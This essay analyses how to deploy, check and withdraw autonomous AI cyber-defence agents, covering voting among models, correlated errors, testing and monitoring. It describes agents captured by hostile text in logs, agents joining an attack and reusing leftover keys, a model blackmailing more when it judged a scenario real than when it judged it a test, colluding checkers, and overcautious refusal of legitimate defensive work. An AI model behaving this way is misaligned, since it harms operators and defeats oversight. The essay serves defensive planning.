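A one-way link doesn't stop bad advice. A captured agent could report that a healthy turbine was about to fail and persuade staff to shut it down. CISA and ASD's ACSC suggest training staff to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration sensors, voltage readings and their own senses. Staff may lose the skills needed for those checks if they rely on the AI for years.

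Sending data out of the plant also creates a security risk. Network diagrams and safety documents remain useful to attackers for a long time, and gathering a site's operating data in one place could help them plan a more precise attack. The operator should send the generator system only the readings it needs and keep the rest inside the plant.

Suppliers' equipment can also bypass the separation, because some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection. Installing one could create a new way into a plant even if a data diode protects its main network. The agencies advise operators to ask whether such products can work without continuous internet access, and to insist on being able to switch the AI features off.

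### Shared data and local authority

Some intrusions can be detected only by looking at several compartments together. Suppose each of the ministry's eight agents raises an alert after ten failed logins from the same address within an hour. An intruder who tries six passwords in each compartment makes 48 attempts without triggering an alert. An agent with access to all eight sets of logs could easily spot the pattern.

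This is one reason defence officials want integrated data. MeriTalk reports that Brian Hermann, the DISA official who wants to automate most routine cyber defence, warned in June 2026 against fragmented AI systems and disconnected databases. DISA had found its security and operational data scattered across the agency and was bringing it together so that AI could draw conclusions from all of it. Hermann expected to finish by the end of the year.

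His argument is stronger for sharing data than for giving one agent authority over every network. The Air Force's cyber command plans to divide its networks into segments and to share threat intelligence with allies, companies and other agencies, according to ExecutiveGov. In the ministry, a central agent could read logs from all eight compartments but have no power to change anything. When it detected the 48 failed logins, it would alert the eight local agents. Each would check its own logs and act only within its own compartment and cap.

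This arrangement would fail if the local agents obeyed every alert. Whoever captured the central agent could isolate computers in all eight compartments by sending false warnings, even though the central agent had no response authority. The local agents should treat its alerts as leads to investigate, and a fixed rule should require some local evidence before they isolate anything. The alerts should also use fixed fields, such as an address and a time, to leave less room for hostile instructions.

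The central agent would still be a valuable target for spies, since its data would reveal weaknesses across the whole ministry. Hermann described DISA's goal as a "consolidated or federated" environment, and the choice affects this risk. A consolidated system copies all the logs to one place. A federated one leaves them in their compartments and lets the central agent query them for counts, such as the number of failed logins from an address in the past hour. Someone who captured the agent would then get counts instead of complete logs, as long as the ministry also limited the number of queries.

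The federated system would be worse at finding attacks that nobody anticipated, because analysts have to know what to ask. The ministry could let a person approve wider access to the logs during a serious investigation and have that access expire afterwards.

Local authority also slows the response to an intruder moving through all eight compartments at once, because eight local checks take longer than one central command. For that case, the ministry could let the central agent block any single outside address everywhere for an hour, unless the address is on a list of essential ones. Isolating computers would remain a local decision, so a false alarm would affect one compartment instead of all eight.

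## Adding independent checks and backup defences

An operator can add redundancy by having several decision-makers check one another, so that a captured agent can't act alone, and by keeping a second defence that still works when the agent is lost. Neither can replace the other. Three agents that vote on every response are useless if an outage at their supplier disables all three. A well-trained night shift could take over during that outage, but it would be too slow to stop a captured agent from isolating 12 login servers in two seconds.

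### What a vote is worth

Suppose the ministry runs three agents on the same network, and each has a 1 percent chance of capture in a year. These are invented inputs. If the chances are independent and any agent can isolate a computer by itself, the chance that at least one agent with that power is captured is

1 − 0.99³ ≈ 2.97 percent.

That is almost three times the risk of running one agent. If two of the three must agree before the enforcement point carries out a command, an attacker needs to capture two, and the chance of that is

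3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.03 percent.

The voting rule also determines whether one captured agent can block a response. If all three agents had to agree, a captured agent could protect an intruder by always voting no, and the chance that at least one agent is captured would again be 2.97 percent. If two votes out of three are enough, a single captured agent can neither force an action nor block one.

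But this calculation assumes that nothing captures several agents at once. Nuclear engineers have a simple way to relax that assumption. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, describes it in a handbook for risk analysts as the beta-factor model. If Q is the chance that a component fails, and β is the share of failures that disable the whole group together, then

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ.

The first term covers failures of one component alone, and the second covers common-cause failures. If a tenth of captures strike all the ministry's agents at once, each agent has a 0.9 percent chance of being captured separately, and there is a 0.1 percent chance that one event captures all three. The chance that all three are captured is then

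0.001 + 0.009³ ≈ 0.001,

or about 1 in 1,000. With independent captures it would be 1 in 1,000,000. The table shows how the results change with the share of captures that have a common cause.

| Share of captures that strike all three agents | At least one captured | At least two captured | All three captured |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 2.97% | 0.03% | 0.0001% |
| A tenth | 2.77% | 0.12% | 0.1% |
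| Half | 1.99% | 0.51% | 0.5% |
| All | 1% | 1% | 1% |

If half of captures have a common cause, requiring two votes only halves the risk compared with relying on one agent. Adding a fourth or fifth agent would barely help, because an event that captures the first three would capture the others too. The ministry would do better to look for what its agents have in common.

The NRC handbook says components can fail together when they share service conditions, an environment, a design or manufacturer, or maintenance. The ministry's agents might read the same attacker-written logs, run on the same servers, use the same model and receive updates from the same administrator. The handbook also warns that a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily mean a different design. Even different designs can share a weak part. At the Sequoyah nuclear plant in 1998, the packing failed on both motor-driven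 and turbine-driven pumps, which were supposed to back each other up.

Nuclear engineers can estimate the common-cause share of failures from years of equipment records. The ministry has no such records for captured agents, so it should try several values and be wary of a design that is safe only at the lowest value. Unlike pumps, the agents also face attackers who will deliberately look for common causes.

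### Separately written programs that failed together

Software engineers once hoped that programs written by separate teams would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile.

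The programs were very reliable. Six never failed in a million tests, and 23 of the 27 succeeded more than 99.9 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some tests eight failed together. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately would still make mistakes on the same difficult parts of a problem.

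*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. At least two programs failed on the same test in 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 if their failures had been independent. Many made the same geometrical mistake, computing the circle that passes through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them.

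Majority voting still cut the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of all the individual failures, and a vote easily overrides a program like that. Voting did much less to prevent failures from the shared mistake. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a group of three failed 419 times.

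A ministry could expect a similar pattern from three voting agents. If one misreads a log entry, the other two will probably outvote it, but if all three misunderstand what a legitimate maintenance tool does, they will agree to isolate the server that runs it.

### How often different models make the same mistake

Buying models from different companies reduces shared errors, but only modestly. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with the third expected if they had guessed at random. After adjusting for accuracy, models from the same company shared wrong answers only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies on that set, and 7 points more often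 on another. More accurate models also shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them, so an operator that buys the best model from each of two companies may get less diversity than it expects.

This limits what voting can achieve. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 problems. Majority votes among three programs achieved 43 percent of the improvement that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently. When one model had written all three, the figure was 27 percent. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, so telling a second copy of the same model to act as a sceptical reviewer may not make it much more independent. The programs' failures also overlapped more on extreme or unusual inputs, which an attacker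 is likely to try.

A majority vote among models can even be less accurate than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the models that were right were often outnumbered.

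Unanimous agreement between models may be more informative than a majority. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) found that four models from different families were unanimously wrong on only 6 of 198 science questions and none of 530 maths problems. Two of those six were marking errors. In the other four, the models all made the same mistake, such as giving a result per mole when the question wanted it per gram. Agreement is less reassuring on harder cases. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven medical AI systems on unusual patients and concluded that asking a second vendor is "not really a second opinion", because most of the systems chose the same wrong answer on 9 of its 11 multiple-choice cases.

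Operators may be able to choose more independent models. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, compared 38 models by compressing their answers to open-ended questions. Two texts compress better together if they share patterns, so the compressed file size gives a rough measure of the models' similarity. They also measured how often the models made the same mistakes on ten unrelated tests. After correcting for chance, the most different pairs had about half as much correlated failure as the most similar pairs. Comparing the meaning of the answers didn't reveal this difference. The relationship was modest, and they tested the models without tools or surrounding software, so an operator would still need to measure shared errors on its own alerts.

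These experiments measured mistakes that no attacker caused, and capture could be more strongly correlated across models. An attacker can buy access to several models and test text on them until one piece captures them all. Friendly Fire worked on models from two companies even without that effort. Using models from different suppliers helps more when the cause is specific to one supplier, such as a poisoned update or a secret loyalty.

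### When the checker is too lenient

Even without colluding with the agent, a checker can approve bad actions if it makes the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues also used models to mark other models' answers. The judges tended to overrate models less accurate than themselves, because they marked wrong answers as right when they had made the same mistake. This effect was especially strong for models from the same company. If the ministry's agent mistakes a backup program for an intruder, a checker from the same company may make the same mistake and approve the isolation.

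Deliberate cooperation between an agent and its checker would be worse. In the July incident, most of the agents already using a shared message board joined an attack that others had started. Nobody had assigned those agents to check one another, so this is indirect evidence about checkers, but an operator shouldn't assume that one agent will restrain another. Two copies of a model might be able to cooperate without exchanging messages if each could predict what the other would do.

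The ministry can make it harder for the agent and the checker to cooperate by giving the checker no free text from the agent, no shared memory and no stake in finishing the agent's task. The checker would still have to read the logs, which may contain text written by the intruder, so the same text could compromise both.

### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend that several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and that both several agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. They also suggest that redundant agents check each other's outputs, and that independent monitoring systems compare what agents report with the system logs.

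This advice is reasonable for random errors and the theft of one agent's credentials. It is weaker against failures that share a cause, because the agencies don't require the agents to run on different models or read different evidence. An operator could follow the advice on consensus by using three copies of one model. Elsewhere in the guidance, the agencies recognise part of the problem, warning that a single compromised agent can spread false information and exploit the others' trust in a consensus, but they give no method for measuring whether the agents are independent.

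The agencies want an uncertain agent to stop and ask a person. Disagreement between checkers is a useful sign of uncertainty, and engineers have long relied on it. Knight and Leveson describe two programs that controlled the slats and flaps on the Airbus A310. If their results differed by too much, the system disconnected, and the crew could land safely using backup procedures. On the Swedish railways, signals turned red when two programs disagreed.

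A computer network has no safe default equivalent to a railway's red signal. If two models disagree about whether an intruder controls a server, isolating the server may stop an essential service, but leaving it connected may let the intruder reach other servers. The ministry therefore has to choose a default for each action. When the models disagree, it could isolate a laptop for 15 minutes, because the employee can usually wait, but leave a server connected and phone the analyst on duty.

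### Choosing a checker

The table compares four possible checks on the ministry's agent.

| Checker | What it may catch | What could defeat it along with the agent | Typical delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second model, same vendor | Random slips, or commands from someone who stole the first agent's credentials | Shared training, hostile text or a bad update | Seconds |
| Model from another vendor | Also faults and updates specific to one vendor | Text that fools both models, or gaps in the logs they share | Seconds |
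| Fixed rules | Any action the rules forbid, whatever the agent's reason | A missing rule, or a permitted command aimed at the wrong machine | Almost none |
| Person | Orders that make no sense in the wider situation | A misleading summary, fatigue or a dishonest colleague | Minutes, or longer at night |

Fixed rules should check every command, since hostile text can't override them and they take little compute to run. But they can't determine whether a particular laptop is really compromised, so another kind of check is useful for that.

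As a check against capture, a model from another vendor is usually worth the extra contract. It will still make many of the same mistakes as the first model, but one company's bad update or dishonest employee is less likely to capture both. A second model from the same vendor is easier to install but adds the least independence. It may be adequate for catching slips in low-risk work, such as naming the wrong computer in a report.

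People's mistakes may overlap less than those of different AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of three models from different companies had an average correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean they always rose and fell together. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. These figures may not apply to an analyst checking an agent, because forecasting differs from network defence and the human figure compares people with each other, not with models. An analyst who reads only the agent's summary also loses much of this independence.

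Combining checks can also create false confidence. An analyst who sees that two models have approved an action may look at it less carefully, even though both models might have missed the same problem. The ministry could ask her to record her own judgement before she sees the models' decisions. That would take longer, so it would suit a few serious decisions, such as disabling an administrator's account, better than hundreds of routine ones.

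### When the agent refuses to help

An agent can also fail by doing nothing. Developers train models to refuse requests that resemble hacking, and defenders often use the same words as attackers. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from an American student competition in which teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2 percent of them.

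The refusals were concentrated in some of the most important work. The models refused 43.8 percent of requests for help with system hardening, which means changing settings to make a computer harder to attack. They also refused 34.3 percent of requests to analyse malware and 18.9 percent of those about responding to incidents, but none about analysing logs. An agent could therefore help search for an intruder and then refuse to help remove one.

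Telling the models that the work was authorised seemed to make them refuse more often. They refused 21.8 percent of requests that mentioned authorisation and 11.6 percent of those that didn't. When the researchers removed the mention from the requests that had it, the refusal rate fell to 13.7 percent. The models may have treated the claim as a trick, since attackers often pretend to be security researchers. This is a problem for an operator who tells the agent in its standing instructions that it has permission to defend the network.

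The study's refusal rates are probably too high for current agents. It used three models from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. Its software also counted vague or evasive answers as refusals. In a sample of 200 answers, the software classified 50 percent as refusals, while human reviewers classified 35 percent that way. If the same ratio applied to system hardening, the true rate would be nearer 31 percent, which would still be a serious problem during an attack.

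Adding more checkers can make refusals more common. Suppose three models must analyse a suspicious program before the ministry blocks it, and each refuses 34.3 percent of the time, independently. If all three have to agree, the chance that at least one refuses is

1 − 0.657³ ≈ 72 percent.

If two are enough, the chance that refusals prevent a decision falls to about 27 percent. The chance would be higher if the same words caused all the models to refuse, and the vote would then offer little improvement over one model. An intruder might provoke refusals by filling a malicious file with alarming language.

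Campbell and colleagues warn that an agent might fail silently and report the task as complete. The ministry should treat a refusal as a fault that needs an immediate response. If the agent declines to analyse a program or doesn't answer within a minute, the case should go to a fixed playbook or an analyst. Before deployment, the ministry could run a few hundred of its past incidents through the agent and count the refusals for each kind of task.

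### Defences that still work without the agent

The ministry needs a plan for losing the agent completely. The supplier may have an outage, staff may have to switch the agent off because they suspect capture, or the agent may refuse to act at a critical moment. ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend "graceful degradation", meaning that a system keeps doing part of its job when some of it fails. They also want operators to be able to restore an earlier version of an agent that is known to behave well. Restoring it would help after a bad update, but the earlier version may be just as vulnerable to prompt injection, so some defences should not depend on any language model.

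Most of these defences already exist. The ministry should keep its SIEM platform's fixed detection rules running, along with a small set of playbooks for obvious attacks. One playbook might isolate any laptop that starts encrypting hundreds of files a minute. Endpoint software should keep blocking known malware by itself, and firewalls should keep the compartments apart. The ministry also needs offline copies of its data, and emergency administrator accounts that the agent can't see or disable.

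Each backup has to be separate from the agent in practice. If the agent can edit the playbooks, someone who captures it can disable them first. If the agent has isolated the identity servers that analysts use to log in, analysts can use the emergency accounts only if those accounts don't depend on the same servers. A single faulty update, like CrowdStrike's in 2024, could also remove both defences if the agent and the endpoint software come from one company.

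Software backups are relatively cheap to keep, but somebody has to update the playbooks when the network changes, or a rule written for last year's servers may isolate the wrong machine. Old rules also produce false alarms, and reducing those is one of the reasons for buying an agent. The ministry could keep ten well-tested playbooks and retire the other hundred, accepting that the ten won't recognise a new kind of attack.

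Human analysts cost much more. Keeping two on duty at all times takes 336 hours of work a week, which is 8.4 full-time staff at 40 hours each, or about ten after allowing for holidays and sickness. At an illustrative $150,000 each, ten analysts would cost the ministry $1.5 million a year. Suppose that losing the agent during an attack would cause $100 million of damage and the analysts could prevent half of it. They would pay for themselves if the chance of such an event were above 3 percent a year. The threshold would be lower if the ministry already needed many of them to approve the agent's requests.

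A small team can't do everything the agent did. In the earlier example of 1,000 alerts at ten minutes each, two analysts would need more than 80 hours, so they need to know in advance which systems to protect and which alerts to ignore. The ministry might tell them to secure the identity servers, close outside connections to the worst-affected compartments and leave ordinary laptops to the playbooks.

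### Keeping human skills in use

The analysts also have to remember how to do the work. Investigating an intrusion takes skills that fade without practice, such as knowing which logs to search first and what normal traffic looks like on a particular network. Suppose five teams of analysts share ten serious intrusions a year, so that each team handles two. If an agent takes over nine of the ten, each team will handle one about every five years, and some analysts will leave before they ever contain an intruder. The intrusions that still reach people will also be harder, since they will tend to be the ones the agent couldn't handle.

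It is uncertain how fast these skills fade in a security operations centre. Simulated exercises can preserve some of them, but an exercise usually has a clear beginning and an intruder whom everyone expects to find. In daily work, most alerts are false alarms, and analysts need practice at telling them from real intrusions.

The ministry could therefore give analysts a random tenth of its real alerts and have them decide on each one before they see the agent's answer. If there are 1,000 alerts a day and each review takes ten minutes, this would take nearly 17 hours a day, or roughly two shifts. It would slow the response to those alerts, so urgent cases would need an exception. But the analysts would stay in practice, and the ministry could compare the agent's judgement with their independent judgement every day.

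The ministry could also run one eight-hour shift a month without the agent. Staff might discover that a playbook had stopped working, that only one person knew the emergency password, or that another team had come to rely on the agent's reports. The ministry should start with quiet weekday shifts, when more people are available to help, and later include nights. If an operator is afraid to switch its agent off for a single shift, it no longer has a usable backup, even if the old tools are still installed.

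## Testing an agent, watching it and withdrawing its authority

Working a shift without the agent prepares staff for its loss. The operator must also decide whether the agent's performance justifies its authority, and be able to withdraw that authority within minutes.

### Qualifying an agent like an analyst

Army Cyber Command qualifies its AI agents somewhat as it qualifies its human analysts. U.S. Army Cyber Command's *Agreements streamline work role qualifications for Army cyber warriors* (2025) describes how it certifies human host and network analysts by work role against a set of Job Training Requirements. An Army task force created and trained the agents in about 45 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* (2026). Each agent has a "job qualification record" and goes on missions with a person watching, according to AFCEA's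 *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). TechRadar's *The US Army is training AI agents to work alongside human forces* adds that an agent's qualification must be approved before its first mission. The Army hasn't said what would make an agent fail.

A qualification of this kind is good evidence of skill. If an agent finds the intruder in 95 of 100 old cases, its supervisors can expect it to do about as well on similar new ones. But a human analyst's certificate leaves out many things that the employer checks in other ways or takes for granted, such as whether the analyst would obey an instruction typed into a log entry. It also covers only one person, whereas 100 copies of an agent would all share any weakness the test missed.

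The hypothetical ministry would therefore need some tests that no human analyst takes. It could put hostile text in the logs or have an employee with no authority over the agent give it an order. It could leave an administrator's password in an old log and see whether the agent uses it. It could set a task that the agent can't complete with its tools and pass the agent only if it reports the problem to a person.

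ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend running such tests at several levels of autonomy, with different tools, and with and without other agents present. They also suggest taking many answers to the same prompt and selecting the best, to find out what an agent can do. For a safety test, the ministry should instead look at the worst answer, because an agent that uses the password in one attempt out of ten has failed.

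### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose the agent completes 300 tests without exceeding its authority. If p is its chance of doing so in any one test, and the tests are independent, the chance of a clean record is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰,

which falls to 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. The ministry can then be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below one in 100. For n clean tests, the limit is roughly 3 ÷ n. An agent that handles 1,000 alerts a day could have this record and still exceed its authority ten times a day. To be equally confident that it would do so less than once a year, the ministry would need about 1.1 million clean tests. That would be impossible for a person, but it may be affordable for software on a simulated network.

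The calculation assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does at work. The Five Eyes agencies warn that agents may change their behaviour during an evaluation. Anthropic measured this in its 2025 blackmail experiments by having Claude Opus 4 consider whether the scenario was real. The model blackmailed the executive in 55 percent of runs where it said the scenario was real, and in 6.5 percent of those where it said it was being tested. A buyer who saw only the second group would have underestimated the risk more than eightfold.

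Those figures come from one old model in one contrived scenario, and what a model writes about its situation may not reflect what drives its behaviour. Newer models are harder to judge. Claude Sonnet 4.5's low blackmail rate could reflect better aims, or only a better ability to recognise the test. An operator would need measurements of the model it plans to use, on tasks like those it will assign.

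If an agent recognises some tests and always behaves well in them, only the other tests provide evidence of how it behaves when it thinks the work is real. Suppose the ministry runs 3,000 tests and finds no misbehaviour, but the agent recognised 90 percent of them. The upper limit on its rate of misbehaviour in work it thinks is real is then 3 ÷ 300, or 1 percent, instead of 3 ÷ 3,000, or 0.1 percent. If it recognised every test, the results set no upper limit.

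The ministry can make it harder for the agent to recognise a test by replaying past incidents on a copy of its network, mixed with ordinary alerts. It can also compare the agent's behaviour in runs where its written reasoning mentions a test with its behaviour in runs where it doesn't. A large difference would be a good reason to delay deployment, but finding none would be weaker evidence for going ahead, since an agent may recognise a test without mentioning it.

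A clean record should therefore be given the most weight where other limits would contain the damage if the record turned out to be misleading. It could help justify letting the agent isolate laptops under a cap of 20 an hour, but it couldn't justify giving the agent power over the ministry's 12 domain controllers, where one failure might lock everybody out. A failed test is more informative than a passed one, even if the agent knew it was being tested, because it shows that the agent can misbehave.

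### Conditions for more authority

Army Cyber Command's plan to loosen its agents' limits gradually is sensible, but success at one task is weak evidence of success at another. An agent that has successfully hunted for intruders for six months could still isolate the wrong server when it is first allowed to isolate servers.

The ministry should therefore run a separate trial for each new action. Before the ministry lets the agent isolate laptops on its own, it could have the agent propose each isolation while an analyst makes her own decision without seeing the proposal. If the agent made 300 proposals and all were right, the ministry could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 100 of the agent's proposals would be wrong. At eight proposals a day, the trial would last 38 days.

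The ministry should write down the conditions for passing before the trial begins, because there will be pressure to pass a promising agent. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told the October conference that "we can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears", according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026). He has a point, since attackers will use AI whatever the Army does, but a board that hears this from above may find it hard to fail an agent that nearly passed. The people who built the agent shouldn't decide the result. Task Force Lexington both develops and trains the Army's agents, so the command's governance board needs members from outside the task force.

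### When to test again

Lieutenant General Eubank told the AFCEA audience that when an Army agent makes a mistake, people teach it the right way and "it goes back in and retrains itself". A person stays much the same after learning from a mistake, but retraining a model to fix one fault can change how it behaves elsewhere, so the agent that returns to work may differ from the one that qualified. If the Army's retraining changes the model's weights, each round should count as a new version. If it only adds a note to the agent's instructions, a shorter test may be enough.

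The ministry could match the tests to the change.

| Change | Before the agent gets its authority back |
|---|---|
| New model, or new weights in the old one | All tests, then a period of recommending only |
| A safeguard or filter removed | All tests |
| New tool, permission or network | Tests of that access, alone and combined with what the agent already had |
| New standing instructions or stored memory | A fixed set of past cases, including the hostile ones |
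| No known change for six months | A random sample of all the tests |

A new model needs the full set of tests even when its developer describes it as safer. GPT-6 Astra did worse than an older OpenAI model in the British supply-chain tests.

Testing every version takes time, and some updates fix urgent security flaws. The ministry could keep the old version in service with reduced authority while the new one handles the same alerts but only recommends actions. If a supplier hosts the model, the contract should require notice of changes and let the ministry stay on a fixed version. ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend attestation, a cryptographic proof that the agent is running the expected, unmodified code. Attestation can confirm that the version in use is the one that passed testing, but not that the testing was adequate.

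### Watching the agent at work

The agencies recommend recording almost everything an agent does, including its tool calls, memory use and reasoning. They admit that the logs can be huge and repetitive, and that agents can work faster than people can follow.

A more manageable approach is to choose a few events that should never happen in normal work and have each trigger an automatic response. The ministry might choose a request to isolate a forbidden machine, an attempt to change the agent's own permissions, a login with a credential that nobody issued to the agent, and a mismatch between the agent's service ticket and the tool's record. If any of these occurred, the enforcement point would restrict the agent to read-only access until a person had reviewed the case. The agencies suggest restrictions like this, which take effect as soon as unexpected behaviour appears.

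The automatic consequence matters because people often explain alerts away, as OpenAI's staff did in June. If their rule had been to suspend the test first and investigate afterwards, they would have needed a reason to restart it.

An intruder might exploit such a rule by planting text that provokes a forbidden request, so that the agent loses its authority to respond in the middle of an attack. The fixed playbooks and the analyst on duty would then have to handle the attack without it for a while. Taking that risk is usually better than leaving authority with an agent that is following an intruder's text, but it is another reason to keep the playbooks working.

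Other signs of trouble build up slowly. Analysts may start to overrule the agent more often, or it may isolate twice as many laptops as it did last month without any rise in attacks. Somebody has to be responsible for checking these numbers every week.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed ten Pentagon officials who were building AI weapons and tools. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The division that helps teach the guidelines had filled three of its ten authorized posts. The survey covered a small sample of more than 300 projects, some at an early stage, and didn't focus on cyber agents. Even so, an official who approves an agent expecting someone to monitor it should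 ask for that person's name.

### The insider-risk recommendations

In the memorandum that classed AI models as insider risks, Pistillo and colleagues propose that the government test each model adversarially in the setting where it will work, monitor it continuously, and keep strengthening the controls that would contain a model that evaded both the tests and the monitoring. They also want a formal programme that defines which behaviours disqualify a model from access and sets procedures for containing it, revoking its authority and reviewing the case. They compare this with the continuous vetting of people who hold security clearances.

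It makes sense to test an agent in the setting where it will be used, because a general safety score can't show what a model would do with a particular ministry's tools. Like other tests, this one is less reliable if the model detects it. Monitoring should be the easiest part to adopt, since the government already monitors user activity on its classified networks, and the same system could cover an agent with its own account. But the software would need a new baseline for normal behaviour, because 400 commands a minute, which would be alarming from a person, might be routine for an agent.

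The memorandum leaves the grounds for disqualification to the future programme. The ministry's list might include using a credential the agent wasn't given, giving false information about its own actions, and trying to change its permissions or monitoring. The ministry would also have to decide whether one occurrence is enough. Unlike revoking an analyst's clearance, which removes one person, disqualifying a model removes every copy at once. Managers will be reluctant to do that during an attack without a working backup, so a disqualification rule is only credible if the operator has one.

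No government appears to have adopted the whole programme. In the United States, several measures from 2026 cover parts of it.

A presidential memorandum of 5 June replaced the earlier policy on AI in national security. One of its four pillars, "assurance", requires systems to be reliable, steerable, controllable and protected from unauthorised interference (Edwards, 2026, *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive*). MeriTalk's *White House Orders AI Push Across National Security Agencies* reports that the presidential memorandum also ordered a policy within 90 days on governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. The insider-risk memorandum has the same goals of steerability and control. To meet that memorandum's recommendations, the policy would also have to specify when a model loses its access, and an official buying an agent should check whether the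 policy does so.

*Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in October. The bill would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon about past cases in which their models evaded safeguards or acted autonomously without being prompted. They would have 72 hours to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model's weights, and seven days to report worrying conduct after finding it material. They would also have to certify every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

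That would give buyers evidence they now lack. But the duties apply to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. Wraithwatch's $30 million contract for autonomous defence wouldn't reach that threshold by itself, and agents that the Army builds for itself could fall outside the bill. The bill also deals mainly with the contractor's security, so a department could receive every report on time and still have no procedure for suspending its own agent.

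The House's defence bill would create a programme to track and fix AI incidents and vulnerabilities across the Pentagon. The House passed it on 22 July, when the Senate was still deadlocked over whether to begin debating its own version, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The bill would also speed up the security authorisation of new models, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*. Faster approval and better incident records could work well together, but only if a model can lose its approval after an incident.

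The Pentagon's own orders in October dealt mostly with other matters. One started a pilot of AI tools for classifying documents. Another, issued on 27 October, required a study of commercial AI and cloud services on classified networks that will cover security approvals and the management of AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

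The Pentagon's contract rules on ideological bias in AI may be the most useful precedent. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* explains that a contractor has 15 business days to respond to a written notice about a model's outputs, and that the Pentagon can treat compliance as a material term of the contract. The Pentagon could write similar rules for unauthorised use of access, with a deadline in hours.

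### Withdrawing an agent step by step

Suppose that at 2:10 a.m. the ministry's agent requests permission to isolate a domain controller. The enforcement point denies the request and cuts the agent back to read-only access. The analyst on duty can't find an innocent explanation, so she starts withdrawing the agent's authority. She shouldn't need a manager's permission, because waking one could take longer than the rest of the withdrawal.

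She revokes the agent's credentials before stopping the program, because a thief could otherwise keep using a stolen key from another computer. Some tools accept a token until it expires, even after the identity service disables the account, so the firewall and endpoint software also need to block the agent directly. Staff then replace every password and key that the agent could have read, because OpenAI's agents used leftover keys to get back in during July. The ministry should measure the time from her decision to the last command that any tool accepts. If that took 12 minutes, an agent without a cap, working at 400 computers a minute, could affect 4,800 more.

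Next she stops every running copy, including helper agents, queued commands and scheduled tasks. To do this, she needs an up-to-date register of what is running and where. Staff should save each copy's memory and working files before deleting anything, or investigators may never learn how the capture happened.

The staff then undo the agent's changes, using the tools' records, not the agent's own description of them. They shouldn't reverse everything at once, because some of the laptops the agent isolated may really be compromised, and reconnecting them would let an intruder back in. They start with administrator accounts and login servers, because everybody else needs them, then move on to detection rules and firewall openings, and finally to the laptops, one by one.

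The records may be incomplete, so the staff also have to look for changes that nobody logged. They compare the current accounts, permissions, detection rules and playbooks with a saved copy that the agent could never edit. They check notes and instructions that other agents read, since a captured agent may have added text to them. They also look for data that left the network. The ministry cannot get that data back, but it can change whatever the data would help an attacker use.

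If the ministry can't repair something, it restores it from a backup that the agent had no permission to reach. The backup should predate the capture, which may have happened long before the first alarm. If somebody captured the agent three weeks ago and the ministry keeps backups for only 14 days, every copy may contain the damage, so some backups should go back several months.

If the agent returns to service at all, it should restart from a version the ministry has tested, with permission only to make recommendations. ASD's ACSC and its partners tell organisations to develop and test procedures for containing a compromised agent and recovering from the compromise. Testing is essential because these procedures depend on registers, saved copies and passwords that can go out of date without anyone noticing.

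### Why emergency accounts must be out of the agent's reach

In 2008, Terry Childs, an engineer for the city of San Francisco, shut the city out of parts of its network and refused to give his managers the passwords. The network kept running, but the city couldn't manage it. Childs finally gave the passwords to the mayor, who visited him in jail.

The city could remove Childs from his job and jail him, but that did not give it back control of the network. It had no independent way in, so it needed his cooperation to recover access. An operator would be in a worse position with an agent, because a personal appeal like the mayor's visit to Childs would be unlikely to persuade it. If the agent held the only working administrator accounts, the operator could also lose the passwords by switching it off.

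An agent could lock a ministry out of its own systems without any bad intent. Changing administrators' passwords is a normal response to an intrusion. An agent with permission to do this might change all of them in one night and store the new ones in a vault that only it can open. If the agent then failed, the administrators would be unable to log in.

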